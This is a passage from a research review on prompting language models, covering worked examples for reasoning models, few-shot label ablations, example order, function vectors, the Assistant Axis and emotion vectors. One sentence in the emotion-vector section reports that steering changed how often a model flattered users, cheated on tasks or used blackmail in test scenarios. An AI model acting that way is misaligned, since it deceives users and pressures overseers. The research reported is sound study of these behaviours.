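The first factor is the probability of writing a particular line of reasoning, and the second is the probability of an answer given that reasoning. The examples can interfere with either, so the team had the models write their reasoning with the examples in the prompt, then removed the examples and asked for the answer. The models did better than with a normal prompt containing one example, but still worse than with no examples. Some of the harm must therefore occur while the models write their reasoning.

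Wang and colleagues describe two ways the reasoning goes wrong. In the first, a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. One AIME question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The worked example asked for two four-digit numbers, made from the same digits, with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The model copied this split and required the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions to each add up to 18.

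This conclusion happens to be correct. A number is divisible by 11 if the difference between those two sums is a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, which is impossible because four different digits add up to at least 10. The model's mistake was to copy the step without this argument and, according to Wang and colleagues, to ignore the requirement that the last digit be even. The example shows copying, but it is weaker evidence that copying leads to false statements.

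In the second kind of failure, the model doesn't adopt a method from the example that would have helped. The example solution listed every pair of neighbours (A–B, B–C and so on) to turn a general rule into specific forbidden patterns. The AIME question was about eight people choosing from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody sits next to two other people. Listing the neighbouring chairs would have shown that the rule forbids three consecutive occupied chairs, but the model skipped this step and assumed that no two people may sit side by side. The correct rule allows 2,907 sets of chairs, while the model's version allows only 9.

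Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, also found that similar examples can mislead. They chose worked examples for each question by similarity and tested five models, two of them reasoning models. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, the most similar examples led to worse results than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Similar examples did better for labelling banking queries, as in the tests with short answers. Banking queries with similar wording usually have the same label, but similarly worded geometry problems may need different methods. One question required the height of a right-angled triangle, and the closest match was a problem about triangles with 60-degree angles, whose shortcut didn't apply.

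This may also explain why Cheng and colleagues' models seemed to ignore their examples while Wang and colleagues' models copied from theirs. Wang and colleagues always used the closest matches, whose solutions were long and looked directly applicable. The two studies also used different kinds of model, so we can't be sure this is the reason.

### Extracting a lesson first

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, Insight-to-Solve, the model first compares the example question with the new one and lists their similarities and differences. It then uses this comparison and the example's solution to write an analysis of which techniques should carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem from a prompt that contains only the question and the analysis, not the example's solution. In an extended version, the model also suggests changes to its own reasoning, reviews them and revises the reasoning up to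 three times.

The method beat direct answering, but it uses several calls to the model per question. Wang and colleagues therefore compared it with majority voting, which has the model solve the problem several times without examples and takes the most common answer. Three votes use about as many calls as the basic method, and 32 use roughly as many as the extended one.

| Model and test | One direct answer | 3 votes | Insight-to-Solve | 32 votes | Extended version |
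|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.00% | 46.66% | 48.00% | 52.00% | 51.33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.00% | 51.33% | 54.00% | 62.00% | 60.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 35.96% | 39.33% | 41.32% | 44.66% | 42.65% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.26% | 53.13% | 53.30% | 55.66% | 55.16% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.50% | 59.50% | 59.60% | 60.31% | 63.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 38.99% | 40.10% | 40.30% | 41.92% | 42.42% |

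The basic method beat three votes by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, less than one of the test's 30 problems, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. The extended version scored lower than 32 votes in four of the six rows. Most of the gain over a single answer therefore seems to come from the extra computation. The lesson from the example adds little, although it no longer does harm.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

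### A simple game

Reasoning models can also do worse on easy tasks when given examples. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, gave 14 models written commentaries on penalty shootouts and asked who had won, sometimes under strange rules such as scoring a point for each miss. Without examples, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, were right every time. With three solved examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, and Nemotron Ultra between 94% and 100%.

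The average over all 14 models fell by about 13 points. It fell almost as much under the normal rules of football as under the strange ones, so the strangeness of the rules was not the cause. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models weren't familiar with the format of the examples, but they don't say whether the sample answers included reasoning. If the samples gave only the winner, they may have led the models to skip the counting. The prompts also contained four similar commentaries, which a model could have mixed up.

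### Examples that supply missing information

Examples can help reasoning models more when a question leaves something out than when it contains everything needed to solve it, as a competition problem does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to predict students' grades from details of their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. In the real data, hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with grades (0.73), and several other details had almost none.

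Without examples, longer reasoning made some models worse at predicting students' grades. Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. With 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades, all nine models made smaller errors, and Opus 4's predictions followed study time more closely, however long it reasoned. In their reasoning, models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used those students' grades as a guide.

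These examples gave only the grade, so they are not worked solutions. They helped because the models could not have worked out how habits related to grades in this data by reasoning alone. For eight of the nine models, the examples also kept the error roughly constant as the reasoning got longer.

### Base models

Base models depend on examples more than the other types do, and longer worked solutions can help them. The Russian technology company Yandex tested this on 500 MATH problems in a report on its own base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Examples with longer reasoning generally raised the scores of that model and other open base models, though the effect varied by model.

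For harder problems, the company removes the examples because they can limit how long a model reasons. It gives each model many attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Its model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base model both solved 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts each. This measure is lenient, since a model that solves a problem only one time in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. Still, the results show that some base models can solve competition problems without worked examples.

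Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, allow a rough comparison of single attempts with and without an example.

| Base model | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1% | close to zero |

The comparison is imperfect because Yandex used temperature 0 with the example and temperature 1 without it. But the differences between models are large, and training probably explains much of them. The last stage of training for Yandex's model used 280 billion tokens of text meant to develop reasoning and tool use. The model is therefore closer to a reasoning model than to GPT-3, and examples seem to hurt its performance as they do for reasoning models.

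### Over a hundred worked examples

Wang and colleagues found harm with one to three examples, but Chung and colleagues used between 16 and 128 and found that more examples usually helped reasoning models. On MATH's geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With its reasoning mode off, the model reached only 65.8% with the same 128 examples. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more examples, but results for models without a reasoning mode were unstable, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 often got worse.

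To test whether the models learned methods from the examples, Chung and colleagues kept the questions and answers but replaced every solution with the solution to the first problem. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B fell from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B from 67.0% to 65.8%. The researchers call these drops clear, but they are only about twelve and six problems out of 479, and each could easily be noise. Most of the gain from going to 128 examples remained even though nearly all the solutions did not match their problems. The examples may therefore work mainly by showing the kind of question and answer to expect.

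Order also mattered, and it mattered more as the number of examples grew, which is the opposite of what happens with short answers. Chung and colleagues represented each example as a vector, so that a sequence of examples traces a path, and measured how sharply the path turns at each one. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the step that leads to example *i*, the turn there is the angle $\theta_i$ between that step and the next one:

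$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_{i+1}}{|\mathbf{d}_i|\,|\mathbf{d}_{i+1}|}$$

The angle is small when the topic keeps developing in the same direction and large when it turns abruptly. Orders with smaller angles tended to give higher accuracy. Rearranging 64 geometry examples in this way raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 75.4% to 80.8%. The gain on number theory was smaller, and with 16 examples the new order did slightly worse.

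Solutions in a model's own style again worked best. Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% on number theory with 128 of its own solutions as examples, compared with 91.2% with the solutions that came with the benchmark.

The smallest number of examples Chung and colleagues tested was 16, so their results don't show that 128 examples are better than none. If the first few examples lower accuracy as much as Wang and colleagues found, the gains from adding more may only make up for that loss.

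### Models these studies leave out

The clearest evidence that worked examples harm reasoning models comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with examples but not without them. Wang and colleagues tested o1-mini with Insight-to-Solve but not with ordinary worked examples, and Gema and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 and o3 examples without solutions. None of these studies gave a closed reasoning model the same problems with and without worked solutions, and none included the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the problems were also mathematical, so the results may not apply to tasks such as legal analysis or planning, where a good solution is harder to recognise and a model's own first approach may be less reliable.

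## Which part of a prompt component does the work

A benchmark can show that a component changes a model's accuracy, but not which part of the component is responsible. The two few-shot examples in the insulin prompt give the subject, the layout, the permitted answers and the correct answer to each sample question, and any of these could help. Researchers test these features separately by changing one and keeping the rest the same, a method called ablation. If the gain remains when every sample answer is wrong, correct answers can't have caused it.

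Researchers have run the same kind of test on role instructions and emotional cues. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models irrelevant names and colours, and Joshi and colleagues added an unemotional distraction. Most ablations concern few-shot examples because they are easier to separate into parts.

### Wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples with labels drawn at random. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and scored each in two ways, which they count as 12 models. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

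If a task has only two labels, random labels are right half the time. Min and colleagues therefore also tried examples with only wrong labels, using two models on both kinds of task. In three of the four combinations, the wrong examples preserved at least 92% of the gain from correct ones. In the fourth, the score was nearly 10 points lower than with correct examples, but still higher than with no examples.

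Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the sample texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the usual scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the possible labels. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the models the kind of text involved and the possible answers.

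In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google flipped the labels in the examples, so that good film reviews were marked negative and bad ones positive. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that normally gets 80% right would still get 80% if it ignored the flip and 20% if it followed the flip perfectly. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, so their result may reflect the models of that time more than few-shot examples in general.

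The Google team also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", which mean nothing until the examples define them. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Instruction tuning helped with these new labels, but it made models less likely to follow flipped ones. With every label flipped, the base model PaLM scored as low as 31% against the original labels, which shows it was following the flipped ones, while the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM never scored below chance.

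Later results for small models are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn flipped labels at all. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as spotting hate speech. That study counts any gain over a prompt without examples as learning, which is easier to achieve than reversing most answers. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt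 a persona.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) repeated the test with a reasoning model. Each prompt contained 32 labeled film-review snippets and no instructions, and the team measured accuracy on 100 new snippets.

| Share of examples with the wrong label | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
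| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 24 points when half the labels were wrong, which is equivalent to random labeling when there are only two labels. The 2022 models had lost at most about 5. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was longest when most of the labels were wrong but a few were right, so that no simple rule fit them all. In one such case, it concluded that the label depended on whether the text contained an even number of the letter "e".

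DeepSeek-R1 may have done what the prompt asked despite scoring 6%. Only the examples defined the task, and a user who labels every good review "Negative" might be using the label in their own way. The practical risk is accidental errors, since a person who copies 32 examples from a badly labelled spreadsheet doesn't want the model to learn the mistakes.

Larger models may be more exposed to this risk. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models of different sizes on prompts with misleading rules. The larger ones were better at learning from ordinary examples but worse at resisting misleading ones. Removing the examples did more to restore correct answers than removing any other part of the prompt.

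### The same label every time

Random labels still show the model every permitted answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, removed that information by giving every example the same label. The main task was to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. With eight examples all labelled "cat", six base models of up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. With four examples of each animal, they got 51% to 86% right. Random labels did little harm, as in the 2022 results.

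The change can be abrupt. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dog descriptions right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but it got none right when all eight were.

Liu then used five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb) as labels. The models gave these words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label position as a complete list of possible answers. This would explain why random labels do so little harm, and why Phi-4-mini's answers collapsed into one label after a single example in Dikaios and colleagues' test. It would also mean that omitting a category from the examples is worse than mislabelling a few of them, at least for small base models.

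The nonsense test is less convincing as evidence of a malfunction, because another nonsense label is a reasonable continuation when every example has one. The effect also shrinks in chat models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B lost only 18 points when the examples had identical labels and the prompt used the model's normal chat layout.

### The order of the examples

The order of few-shot examples can affect accuracy even when their text, their labels and the length of the prompt stay the same. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reordered four film-review examples in prompts for the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

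"Calibrate Before Use" traced much of the variation in GPT-3's few-shot accuracy to biases towards particular answers. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels that came near the end. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. It also favoured words that were common in its training data. On a set of encyclopedia entries with equal numbers in each category, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

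To measure the bias, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but after two examples GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

$$q_k \propto \frac{p_k(\text{review})}{p_k(\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, which means GPT-3 could often tell good reviews from bad ones even when its raw answers were poor.

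Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and found no order that worked well everywhere. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters but 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rankings of the 24 orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Larger models were more stable on film reviews, but when telling opinions from facts, even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy still varied a lot depending on the order.

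The order of few-shot examples matters much less in newer models, but it still affects accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on 15 models including GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the examples changed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten orders will typically beat the worst by about 6 points. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

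Researchers can find the best order for few-shot examples by testing many orders on questions with known answers, and *Order Matters* found that about 250 questions were enough. But the best order for school mathematics problems was no better than a random one on competition problems. If a comparison of two prompts uses one fixed order for each, one prompt could easily score higher only because its order was lucky.

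### Length and content

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so a change in the answers could come from the length alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate the two effects. The study tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks in Ukrainian. The models sorted 204 news texts into seven topics and predicted which of seven outcomes a court had reached in each of 196 cases. Two models gave answers in an unusable form, so the results cover the other ten.

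Examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news but by only 3.4 points on legal cases. The legal examples may have been too short to help. Court decisions in the collection typically run from 5,000 to 30,000 characters, but Ovcharov cut each example to 300 to fit the prompts into the smaller models. An excerpt that short may leave out the facts that decided the case.

Some of the gain on news may come from the examples showing the model how to format its answer. Mistral 7B had the largest gain, from 6.9% to 54.4%. Guessing among seven topics would give about 14%, so without examples the model was probably giving many answers that the scoring program couldn't match to a topic.

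A common explanation for cases where examples hurt is that they distort the model's internal state. Ovcharov tested this with vectors. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The study compared the vector **h** at the position where the answer begins, with and without examples:

$$\text{shift}_{\text{FS}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{ZS}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{FS}})$$

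ZS stands for zero-shot and FS for few-shot. The shift is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. To estimate how much of it comes from length, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length:

$$\text{shift}_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{ZS}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{rand}})$$

The remainder, which the study calls the content delta, is the part attributed to what the examples say:

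$$\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \text{shift}_{\text{FS}} - \text{shift}_{\text{rand}}$$

| Model | News accuracy, no examples | Gain on news (points) | Gain on legal cases (points) | Total shift | Content delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 33.3% | +23.5 | +3.1 | 0.610 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | +47.5 | +5.1 | 0.451 | 0.246 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% | +29.4 | +9.7 | 0.327 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | +37.3 | +9.7 | 0.325 | 0.219 |
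| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.277 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4% | +26.0 | +1.0 | 0.219 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | +35.0 | −0.5 | 0.201 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | +14.7 | +1.5 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% | +2.5 | +4.6 | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.319 | 0.067 |

On news, models whose internal state changed more in response to the content of the examples (the content delta) benefited more from them, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (*p* = 0.043). That correlation contradicts the idea that a larger change means more harm. The total shift did not predict the gain (*r* = 0.20).

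With only ten models, the correlation is fragile. It falls to 0.50 without Granite 8B, and on the legal cases it was 0.59 (*p* = 0.074). A simpler predictor is news accuracy without examples. Ranking the same ten models by it gives a correlation of about −0.75 with the gain, because weaker models had more room to improve. The weaker models also tended to have larger content deltas, so the delta may partly measure how badly a model did without examples.

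The paper's abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but in the detailed results the share is below 40% for nine of the 12 models. It is highest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 79%. Random text differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar as well as content, so the control doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. Ovcharov suggests shuffled or wrongly labelled examples as further controls.

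In the last experiment, Ovcharov blocked the final token from attending to the examples, so it could not draw information from them directly. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that did worse with examples on both tasks. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples was doing harm.

That conclusion rests on very few answers. The rise from 55.9% to 59.3% amounts to seven of the 204 texts, and the advantage over using no examples is two texts. Adding examples had originally reduced the number of correct answers by five for the news texts and two for the legal cases, and neither drop was statistically significant. The tokens of the news text could still attend to the examples, so some information may have reached the answer indirectly. The test also covered only one model, which had been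 compressed to save memory, and the compression may have contributed to the loss.

### Vectors that stand for a task

Besides blocking attention, researchers can intervene inside a model with activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another. Liu used it on Pythia-1B, which got none of the dog descriptions right after eight "cat" labels. Copying the output of three attention layers from a run with good examples raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the same as the 0.443 in the good run.

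A related measurement in Llama 3.2 1B estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped after each layer. In the middle layers, the model favoured "dog" almost every time, even when all the examples had the label "cat". The last few layers reversed this. So the model still worked out the right answer, but the bad examples stopped it from giving that answer.

The same approach can identify what good examples contribute. According to *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry the task that the examples imply. Adding up the outputs of these heads at the last token gives a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes this for a prompt *p* as

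$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and *a*(*p*) is the output of one of them. The researchers then add the vector to the model's internal state *h* while it processes a prompt that has no examples:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v(p)$$

The number α sets the strength. If the examples paired words with their opposites, the model should continue "hot:" with "cold", even though the new prompt has no mention of opposites. Hendel and colleagues found something similar in 2023 and called it a task vector.

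Function vectors support the idea that few-shot examples mostly tell a model which task to do. If one vector can replace several examples, the model doesn't need their exact wording when it answers. Function vectors are weaker evidence about how models normally use examples, because researchers search for the layer and strength at which the vector works best. Success therefore shows that the vector can produce the behaviour, but not that it is the only way to do so. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that these methods also don't distinguish a fixed direction for a task from a change that depends on the particular input.

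*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that adding function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to perform a task. In models where the vectors did work, they tended to do so only when taken from the colon just before an answer. These models seem to assemble the task description just before answering.

Besides naming the task, a worked solution gives a model steps to copy, as Wang and colleagues saw with similar competition problems. Function vectors for simple word tasks may therefore explain little about why worked examples harm reasoning models.

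### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what a role instruction changes inside a model. They compared 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and hive, in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, or 1,200 answers per role. The team used a judge model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the model's internal vectors over the rest to get a vector for the role.

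They then looked for the main direction in which the role vectors differ. In all three models, roles close to an ordinary chat assistant, such as evaluator and consultant, were at one end, and characters such as bard and ghost were at the other. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average vector for the model's normal behaviour minus the average vector for the roles. A model's position on this axis indicates how far the model has moved from its usual character.

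Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by pushing models along it while the models answered questions such as "What is your name?" They gave the models 50 roles from near the Assistant end. Without the push, the models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as an AI. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. When pushed away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma respond in mystical, theatrical prose.

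This fits the benchmark results for expert roles. "You are a lawyer" seems to leave most of the Assistant persona in place, so there's little reason to expect a large change in what the model can do. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues didn't compare models' accuracy with and without a role, so this explanation is still a guess.

The closest they came to testing accuracy was an experiment that limited how far a model could move from the Assistant end of the axis. With the best settings, the limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a villainous persona, while scores on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The team chose those settings partly because they preserved the scores, so the result shows that such settings exist but doesn't rule out that the axis can affect accuracy.

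The axis also links roles with emotional language. In long conversations with users simulated by language models, the three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The most recent user message predicted a model's position on the axis much better than it predicted the change from one reply to the next. Results may differ with real users and newer systems, since none of the three was a reasoning model or among the strongest of its time.

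### EmotionDecode and emotion vectors

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, tried to explain why emotional phrases had seemed to help in their EmotionPrompt experiments. Their method, EmotionDecode, averages the numbers that represent all the encouraging phrases inside Llama 2 13B Chat, then converts the average back into text. The result was gibberish beginning "llamadoagneVerprisefunc". They report that adding such strings to a prompt also raised performance, and they compare the effect to that of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward.

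If gibberish works as well as encouragement, the emotional meaning of the phrases probably isn't what matters. To support the dopamine analogy, the researchers would need to average a set of neutral sentences in the same way and show that the result doesn't help. Even then, a string that raises scores is not evidence of a reward system, because the method doesn't measure one.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence that models represent emotions internally. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

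The emotion vectors responded to the meaning of a prompt and not just to emotional words. A message about unemployment and an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector, although the word wasn't in the message. In another test, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller, and the vectors' activity changed when the researchers altered only the number of milligrams.

To test cause and effect, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and calculated a chess-style rating for each. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model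 feels anything.

It also doesn't show that emotional cues improve answers. The vectors in the preference test were half the typical size of the model's internal state at those layers, and a sentence like "This is very important to my career" may have a far smaller effect. A preference between two activities is also easier to change than the answer to an arithmetic problem. A cue could strongly activate an emotion vector without changing accuracy, which would fit the results of Zhao, Yang and colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues. To connect the two kinds of evidence, someone would have to add an ordinary emotional cue to benchmark questions, measure how much it changes the activation of these vectors, and then cancel that change to see whether any answers revert.

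## Ratings of open-ended answers: tone, depth, clarity and format

Role instructions and emotional cues hardly change a model's accuracy on most benchmarks, but they may change how its answers read. Studies measure this effect with ratings by judge models or people.

### Expert roles add depth and cost clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the finding Kassis cites, that roles make answers deeper but less clear. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, each with four different prompts. The first had no role, and the second had a short generic one, such as "You are an expert economist". The other two drew on a library of 38 longer role prompts. The third used the role whose vector was closest to the question's, and the fourth used the role Gemini Flash picked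 as best from a shortlist of close ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Closest role | Role picked by Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
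| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.922 | 3.911 |
| Reported average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

The average hardly changes because the gains and losses cancel out. With the best method of choosing a role, depth rose by 0.285, a little over half a standard deviation, and clarity fell by 0.346. The plain mean of the six ratings is 4.33 both with no role and with the best role selection. The reported averages are slightly higher, possibly because some answers have no score for one quality. An average also weights all six qualities equally, but someone who cares mostly about clarity would do better without a role.

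Two features of the test make the trade-off between depth and clarity look more general than it is. Clarity without a role was already 4.896 out of 5, so a role could hardly have raised it. Xiao and colleagues also wrote their 38 role prompts to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing, so the judge found much of what the prompts were written to produce. The short generic role, which is closer to what people type, had a milder version of the same effect, raising depth by 0.185 and lowering clarity by 0.180. It also slightly lowered safety.

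The effect of roles also depended on the type of question. On 850 questions that asked for advice, answers scored 4.403 with the best role selection and 4.376 with no role. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, they scored 4.319 with the best role selection and 4.435 with no role. The loss on explanations was about four times as large as the gain on advice. Roles did better than no role in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), and worse in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that patients and clients benefit from caution and structure, while people who want to understand inflation mostly need plain language.

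These results come from one small answering model, invented questions and one judge model. Answers given with longer role prompts were also substantially longer, and judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. This could account for some of the gain in depth, but it can't explain why the same judge gave the answers lower ratings for clarity.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same tasks with and without a persona, for models from the Qwen, Gemini, Claude and GPT families. The answers with a persona were longer and showed more expertise, but they also contained more unsupported claims about the real world. The study also controlled for length, both by repeating its analysis on pairs where one answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other and by adjusting statistically.

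Researchers should adjust for length when answers are long for reasons unrelated to the persona. Here, however, the persona causes the length, and both the expertise and the unsupported claims appear in the extra text, so adjusting for length removes part of the persona's effect. The study takes this view, which seems right to me for anyone deciding whether to use a persona, since they will get the long answer whether or not the ratings are adjusted.

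Answers with a persona were also much worse at meeting the constraints in a task, and length doesn't explain the decline. Over about 33,000 checks of individual constraints, the odds of meeting one with a persona were 0.124 times the odds without, or 0.127 times after adjusting for length. For a model that normally met a constraint 90% of the time, this would mean meeting it about 53% of the time. The decline also appeared in the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, whose answers lengthened much less than Qwen's.

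### Personas of three lengths

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), which Search Engine Journal reported on as PRISM, tested twelve personas on six open models. Three were instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one was the larger Mixtral, and two were small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Eight of the personas were experts, such as a mathematician, a software engineer and a humanities scholar. The other four were defined by behavior and were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. Each persona was written at three lengths of about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician."), 75 tokens and 150 tokens.

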